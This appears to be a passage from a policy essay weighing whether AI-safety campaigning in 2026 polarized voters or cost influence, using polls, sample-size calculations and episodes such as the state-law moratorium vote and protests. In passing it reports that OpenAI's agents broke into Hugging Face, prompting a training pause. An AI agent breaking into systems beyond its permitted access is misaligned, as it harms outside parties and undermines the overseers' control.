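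Figures on the technology right began attacking safety advocates almost immediately, calling them doomers, linking them to the "woke left" and effective altruism, and accusing them of running a paid influence campaign. Raw Story's *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026) reports that by September 14 Trump was playing down the fears and arguing that the country had to beat China. He also posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX". Around the same time, the White House shared a Pentagon account's post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

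Johnston wanted to know who was behind the attacks. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect over 10,000 tweets, identify dozens of accounts promoting them, and sort the posts into nine lines of attack. All nine had been around for some time and spiked after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or to political groups the industry supports, such as Leading the Future. Others had no known industry ties, and a few were on the left.

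Johnston is not neutral, since he founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that criticizes AI companies. He argues that the accusation of a coordinated campaign fits the accusers as well as it fits their targets, though he acknowledges that wealthy funders also support safety groups. He searched for accounts that were pushing the attacks, so he learned a lot about who took part and when, but the tweets he found can't show what critics without industry ties would have done on their own. He thinks the effort is working and cites the White House's involvement, which is evidence about politicians but not about whether any voters changed their minds.

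The polls don't settle that. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that favorable opinion of AI rose from 42 to 46 percent between early September and early October, while unfavorable opinion fell from 51 to 45 percent, which a critic could take as a sign that the warnings had backfired. But Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the end of September, found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March, and that 73 percent worried it could threaten human survival.

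### Advocates, industry or the president?

If advocacy itself caused the party divide, warnings should make Republicans less supportive of AI safety, even when no company or politician has replied to them. In an experiment, Republicans who read a warning would then be less worried than those who read nothing. The message experiments so far suggest that warnings raise concern on average, but concern could still rise in one party and fall in the other.

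If industry-funded groups caused the partisan division, their attacks should follow threats of regulation, whether or not anyone is campaigning in public. Accounts with the same backers should take up the same themes at the same time, and Republicans who see many posts from those accounts should change their views more than Republicans who don't.

Party cues would produce a different pattern. Opinion should move after Trump speaks, mostly among people who follow politics and identify strongly with a party, and mostly on questions where he has taken a side. Democrats should move in the opposite direction. If Trump reversed his position, many of his supporters should follow him.

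Party cues are the explanation that best fits the polls. The gaps between the parties are widest on questions about Trump himself, narrower on how fast AI should be developed, where he has taken a side, and narrowest on whether AI needs to stay under control. Even so, 73 percent of Republicans put safety first within days of his attacks on "doomers", so most had not followed him in dismissing the risk. Johnston's timeline suggests that industry groups played some role in the argument among politicians. There is almost no evidence that warnings by themselves repel Republicans.

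All three explanations could be true if Coxon's thread alarmed people, industry groups attacked in response, and Trump took the groups' side. What matters then is whether politicians would fight over AI even without the advocacy, and Elmore was probably right that they would. Politico's *Poll* (2026), published in May, describes the administration telling Utah Republicans that it opposed their AI safety bill and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, resisting Trump's efforts to override state AI laws. The White House had chosen its side months before Coxon resigned, so his thread may have affected when the fight happened more than who took part. It may also have raised support for regulation.

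Politicians look more divided than voters. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) covers three major proposals in Congress to regulate the most advanced AI. Two come from Democrats, Representative Lori Trahan and Senator Adam Schiff. The third, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, has one Republican backer. Narrower measures have drawn more bipartisan support. For example, Republican Senator Chuck Grassley and Democrat Chris Coons together introduced a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 70 percent of Republicans and 68 percent of Democrats supported it.

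Sponsorship is a crude measure. There are only three proposals, members of Congress introduce some bills to make a point, and a Republican who privately favors regulation still has reason not to oppose Trump. There is also no comparable set of bills from before the campaigning. But if Leicht and others worry mainly about losing votes in Congress, having only one Republican among the sponsors should concern them more than a 7-point gap among the public.

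### The climate precedent

People who fear polarization often point to climate change. In *Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?* (2024), Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, found that American environmentalism is unusually partisan compared with other issues, other countries, and the United States in earlier decades. Richard Nixon, a Republican, created the Environmental Protection Agency. Heninger concludes that the split was not inevitable and traces it to choices by activists, industry and politicians.

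Republicans and Democrats currently give similar answers about losing control of AI, but environmental protection also had support in both parties for years before they split. That history is a good reason for caution, but it is much weaker as evidence against advocacy. It is only one case, and environmental groups, fossil fuel companies and party leaders were all active in the same period, which leaves the same three possible causes as in September 2026. The industries also differ, since several heads of AI companies have publicly asked for a slower pace, which makes it harder for a party to present safety as an attack on business.

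Garrison Lovely, a journalist who covers AI, argues in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (2026) that the fear of polarization is misplaced. He agrees that a more hostile right would be bad, but thinks that partisans who take up a popular and salient cause improve their own image without hurting the cause's. He wants advocates to work with anyone who has a large audience, left or right, and expects that to put pressure on Trump.

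Lovely's premise about popularity is sound. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71 percent preferred candidates who support stricter rules for AI. His examples are less convincing. He notes that Trump backed down on tariffs and the federal deployment in Minneapolis, both times under fierce partisan criticism. But falling markets also pushed Trump to retreat on tariffs, and market pressure would probably work against a pause on AI. Lovely acknowledges that it will be exceedingly difficult to get Trump to do something Trump expects to hurt the stock market.

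Lovely's next example is that Republican attacks over the border didn't make Joe Biden want to loosen border controls. This shows that a president needn't react to criticism out of spite, but not how his voters react. Another example is Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, whose opposition to Flock surveillance cameras won approving posts from people on the right who otherwise dislike him. But those people chose to post, and their posts wouldn't reveal whether others had quietly begun to like the cameras because Sanders opposed them. An experiment could settle whether his support for an AI law turns Republicans against it by telling a random half of them that he supports the law and comparing their views of it with the other half's.

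Lovely also says that criticism of Trump's unpopular policies hurt him and helped his opponents. Criticism over AI may be hurting him too. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) found that 57 percent thought Trump had handled AI poorly, 7 points more than in March. EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that only 26 percent of registered voters approved in November. But his opponents had gained little by late September, when Democrats led on trust over AI by just 2 points in AP-NORC's poll. Environmental protection was popular too when it became a party issue, so popularity can't fully protect a cause from becoming partisan.

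### How big a change could a poll detect?

Even if a pollster had asked the same question before and after September, the polls could easily have missed an important change. In a typical poll with 400 supporters of each party and answers near 50 percent, the standard error (a measure of how much a result varies by chance) is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) for each party, or 2.5 points. A change in the party gap depends on four such results, two parties in two polls, so its standard error is √4 × 2.5, or 5 points.

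Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change, using a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate. That requires a change of about 2.8 standard errors, or 14 points. If the gap had really widened by 7 points, the two polls would have had only about a 30 percent chance of detecting it.

Four hundred people per party is a realistic sample size even for a good poll. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 people but had to weight their answers to match the population, which made the results less precise. Its margin of error was 2.9 points, the same as for a simple random sample of about 1,140 people. If 35 percent of those belong to each party, that leaves about 400 in each.

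Interviewing the same people twice would make smaller changes detectable, because most people's answers don't change much. If the correlation between a person's two answers were 0.75, the standard error would halve and a 7-point change would be detectable. Asking fresh samples the same questions is less efficient but still useful. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did this in February–March and June–July, with about 1,300 adults each time and breakdowns by party. Another round would allow a comparison across September, but it couldn't separate the effect of Coxon's thread from the effects of the attacks or Trump's posts, because they all came so close together.

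An experiment could test whether a warning about AI risk affects Democrats and Republicans differently, but it would need many more people than one that measures only the average effect. If *N* participants are split evenly between a warning and no warning, the standard error of the average effect is 1/√*N*. Detecting a 3-point effect then takes (2.8 / 0.03)² people, or about 8,700. Comparing the parties means comparing two effects, each measured on half the sample. This doubles the standard error to 2/√*N*, so detecting a 3-point difference takes four times as many people, or about 35,000.

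Larger differences can be detected with much smaller samples, and a 10-point difference between the parties would take only about 3,100 people. If Trump's statements shift his supporters' views by that much, a researcher could test for the effect for the price of an ordinary survey experiment, by showing everyone the same warning and adding his "HOAX" post for a random half.

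## Has campaigning cost influence with AI companies and governments?

Opinion polls can't show whether campaigning has made AI companies and officials less willing to listen to people worried about catastrophe, because few people decide whom to listen to, and they often decide in private.

### Confronting the companies

Safety researchers inside AI companies have won some concessions by persuasion. Transformer credits them with securing significant computing power for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Critics fear that confrontational campaigning puts this influence at risk. A manager who walks past a picket every morning may start to associate safety with people who want to close the company, and then pay less attention to colleagues with similar worries.

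Activists have given managers at AI companies some cause for resentment. In 2025 Michaël Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices because he thought a one-day protest was too easy to ignore. In March 2026 he organized a rally outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, where protesters wanted chief executives to commit to a pause if everyone else did.

Within months, the companies had moved closer to the protesters' position. In early June, Anthropic called for an internationally coordinated agreement to pause or slow the development of the most advanced models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). In the July open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace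 of automated AI research. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed him within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

Three years of essays and protests, then, had probably not made company leaders unwilling to consider slowing down. But without the protests, the companies might have moved sooner or further toward doing so.

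In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said he had felt that breach "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause its training. The break-in can't be the whole explanation, since Anthropic had called for a coordinated slowdown the month before.

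Advocacy is another possible cause, since Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic four days before Amodei's essay. Berkowitz suggests that endorsing a slower pace may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others, at a time when Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced AI. That would fit Elmore's view that companies make concessions when the alternative is worse. But this is a reporter's interpretation of the companies' motives, and the same incidents and rapid progress had alarmed politicians too.

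The companies also conceded less than the protesters wanted. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the employees asked for tools that governments could use later, not for an immediate slowdown. Amodei thinks the pause proposals of 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. In November 2026, he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

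### Did warnings start the race?

Some critics also argue that those who feared superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, inspired entrepreneurs to build it by spreading the belief that it was possible and immensely powerful. Transformer reports that *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller about the danger, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. In his account of Anthropic, Amodei says he hoped that a careful company could draw its rivals towards safer practices, but he acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

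If these companies brought dangerous AI closer, the warnings increased the risk they were meant to reduce. This charge has better evidence than most, because it concerns real companies and at least one founder has described his reasons. But it is hard to tell what would have happened without the warnings. DeepMind already existed when Bostrom's book came out, and Amodei attributes his move into AI in 2014 to the progress he had seen and his hopes for medicine. Even without the book, investors would probably have put a lot of money into AI once it started working well. The warnings might have brought that investment forward by several years or hardly at all, and the size of the harm depends on how much sooner it came.

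Even if the charge is right, it doesn't favor inside influence over public advocacy, because an entrepreneur could draw the same lesson from a private conversation as from a bestseller. The critics also expect a government persuaded of AI's importance to build it for military use instead of restraining it. The Trump administration does want to stay ahead of China, and it could have accepted from the warnings that AI is powerful while rejecting that it is dangerous. But AI companies were also promoting the idea that AI is powerful, with far more money.

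### The vote on state AI laws

In 2025 Republicans tried to use Trump's tax bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this moratorium, even though White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it and major technology companies had made it their top priority (Bloomberg Government, *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill*, 2025). Leicht attributes the defeat to opposition that looked spontaneous, and argues that earlier movement-building would have let the moratorium's supporters dismiss the angry calls as manufactured.

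Much of the opposition to the moratorium was openly organized. Americans for Responsible Innovation helped assemble a coalition of more than 130 advocacy groups and another of 260 state legislators, and helped gather over 25,000 petitions from voters. Leicht could reply that many opponents plainly had their own reasons, including 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. He also says PauseAI's contribution was tiny compared with the campaign led by right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, which left the moratorium's supporters with little to expose.

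Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* reports that Ted Cruz, the senator behind the moratorium, blamed its defeat on China, California's governor, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups", among others. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium. His complaint is a poor test of Leicht's argument because it came too late to change any votes and ignored the many Republicans who opposed the moratorium.

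The moratorium's defeat was less certain than the lopsided result makes it look. Marsha Blackburn, its loudest Republican opponent, had agreed with Cruz to shorten it to five years and exempt certain state laws. That morning it seemed to have enough votes to pass, according to an account on techyes. Bannon and the conservative activist Mike Davis then spent 24 hours campaigning against the deal. Other groups warned that a loophole could strip Blackburn's state, Tennessee, of its protections for children and artists, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). Blackburn withdrew and the deal collapsed, which left other senators little reason to defend a losing measure.

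A five-year moratorium might well have passed without the campaigning, so the vote is some of the best evidence that campaigning on AI can change what a government does. But the arguments that seem to have mattered were about children, artists, states' rights and the risk that states would lose broadband money. We can't tell from the vote whether senators would have listened to a movement focused on extinction, or whether such a movement would have made the moratorium's other opponents easier to dismiss.

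### Supporters in Parliament and critics in Washington

In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI counts over a hundred parliamentarians who support its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. So many named supporters would be surprising if talk of extinction were politically damaging. But ControlAI briefs politicians in person as well as campaigning publicly, and the count can't be used to separate the effects of the two. Some supporters may also have held the same view before anyone contacted them. The list omits anyone who was put off by the approach, the group that matters most for detecting backfire.

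Critics of advocacy could cite the reception of Amodei's November plan in Washington as evidence of backfire, but Sacks, who criticized the plan, would probably have opposed it even if nobody had campaigned for it, since he had supported the moratorium on state laws a year earlier. Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, including independent testing, evaluators working inside AI companies and limits on how quickly AI could develop its successors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sacks called this "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies could afford the rules and startups couldn't.

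According to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, Sacks had also suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". Leicht predicted that politicians would believe accusations like this one. But in September, legislators were begging the House speaker to keep Congress in session to deal with AI. The accusation evidently hadn't convinced them that the worry was fake, although they had passed no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

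*Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) comes closest to direct testimony about lost influence. Lawmakers and White House advisers told Curi that AI leaders were becoming a political liability, partly because they kept warning of catastrophe while also promising prosperity. Republican senator Bernie Moreno complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". This is evidence that warnings can irritate officials, but these officials were talking about executives who sell the technology they warn about, and they may react differently to campaigners who don't sell it.

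Officials also complained that Amodei had attended a gathering with Trump without disclosing safety incidents that affected government websites, and that Anthropic had proposed a bill that would override state AI laws. Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the affected agencies after it finished reviewing the incidents. Officials don't appear to have cut the company off, since Anthropic says it is still working with the administration on how companies should report incidents. Even if they had, these other complaints would make it hard to tell whether the company's warnings were the reason.

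### Threats and violence

OpenAI locked down its offices in response to a threat in November 2025, purportedly from a senior member of Stop AI, a group that opposes superintelligence. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence, and PauseAI already barred its members from any illegal activity.

The following April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, and reportedly found a manifesto listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk, and was the person who had reportedly posted on PauseAI's Discord server. PauseAI called violence "antithetical to everything we stand for". Within 48 hours, police arrested two more people over shots fired at the house, but they reportedly had no connection to him.

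Some organizations expect to be judged by what their associates say. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, parted ways with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that people would want to shut the technology down. The center thought the association could hurt it and may have been right, but its decision isn't evidence of how any official reacted.

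Nobody appears to have measured whether support for AI safety, or its advocates' access to companies and officials, changed after either incident. Public events since then don't suggest a large loss of influence. Pachocki signed the employees' letter about three months after the attack, and Altman endorsed a slower pace five months after it. But PauseAI could have lost access to OpenAI even as the company moved towards its position.

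It is also unclear whether advocacy made the violence more likely. Someone who believes a company may kill everyone could conclude that attacking it is justified. Transformer acknowledges this danger but points out that decades of climate activism have led to less violence than one might expect if warnings of catastrophe reliably radicalized people. It also argues that political organizing gives angry people something better to do. If so, some campaigns could prevent attacks, though no one could identify the attacks prevented.

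### Decisions that leave no trace

Lost influence is hard to detect. An official who decides not to meet an advocate rarely says so. The request goes unanswered, or an assistant says the calendar is full. If a protest dissuades a company from inviting a researcher to advise it, or a senator from offering an amendment, there is no record of the lost invitation or amendment.

Even complete records might contain too few decisions to reveal a loss of influence. Suppose officials accept half of a group's meeting requests, and an unpopular protest cuts this to 40 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop, the usual standard, the group would need about 380 requests before the protest and 380 after it. This assumes that the requests are independent, but one office may receive several. Major votes are too rare for researchers to use this method.

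Other events can also change advocates' access far more than a protest does. Safety advocates had some success through inside influence during Joe Biden's presidency, including a 2023 executive order on AI, which the Trump administration rescinded. Anyone tracking their influence across that change of government would have seen it fall sharply, and could easily have blamed whatever campaign was running at the time.

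Asking people for their reasons is of limited help because they may have motives for not giving the real ones. An official who never wanted to regulate AI can blame the activists' behavior, which sounds better than admitting that nothing would have persuaded him. A chief executive who changed his mind may prefer to credit his company's research, since crediting protesters would encourage more protests.

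Claims of success have the same problems. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America said pressure from advocacy groups had been key to the moratorium's defeat, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025). The timing of Blackburn's reversal supports him, but advocates have as much reason to claim victories as their opponents have to call the advocates a liability. The public would also have seen the same campaign and vote if a private call from a governor had changed her mind.

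Signatures are easier to count, but a better measure of success would be whether politicians and companies support a specific law after signing, when doing so hurts their interests. On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Like the employees' letter and ControlAI's list, the accord could lead to laws, but nobody has to obey it.

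### Keeping better records

Advocacy groups could log every meeting they seek, with the date, office, subject and reply, including refusals and silence. They would need to start before a campaign, and groups not involved in it should keep logs too. If officials turned everyone away at the same time, an election or a busy legislative session would be a more likely cause than the protest. If only groups with visible links to the protesters lost access, guilt by association would become much more plausible.

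Neutral researchers could also interview officials and company staff in confidence. To avoid suggesting an answer, they should ask about particular decisions, such as which groups an office stopped meeting and when, before mentioning any protest. Checking the replies against calendars and emails would help expose convenient explanations. People who recently left their jobs would be worth interviewing because they have less reason to protect a relationship.

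Finally, supporters and critics of a campaign could write down what they expect before it begins. Leicht's warning that officials would come to dismiss public concern has no deadline or threshold, so either side can claim that events have confirmed it. It would be more useful to forecast how many Senate offices would accept a meeting in the next six months if a protest went ahead, and how many would if organizers called it off. Only the forecast for what the organizers actually did could be checked. But over many campaigns, including some that organizers cancelled for unrelated reasons, it would become clear whose forecasts deserved more trust.
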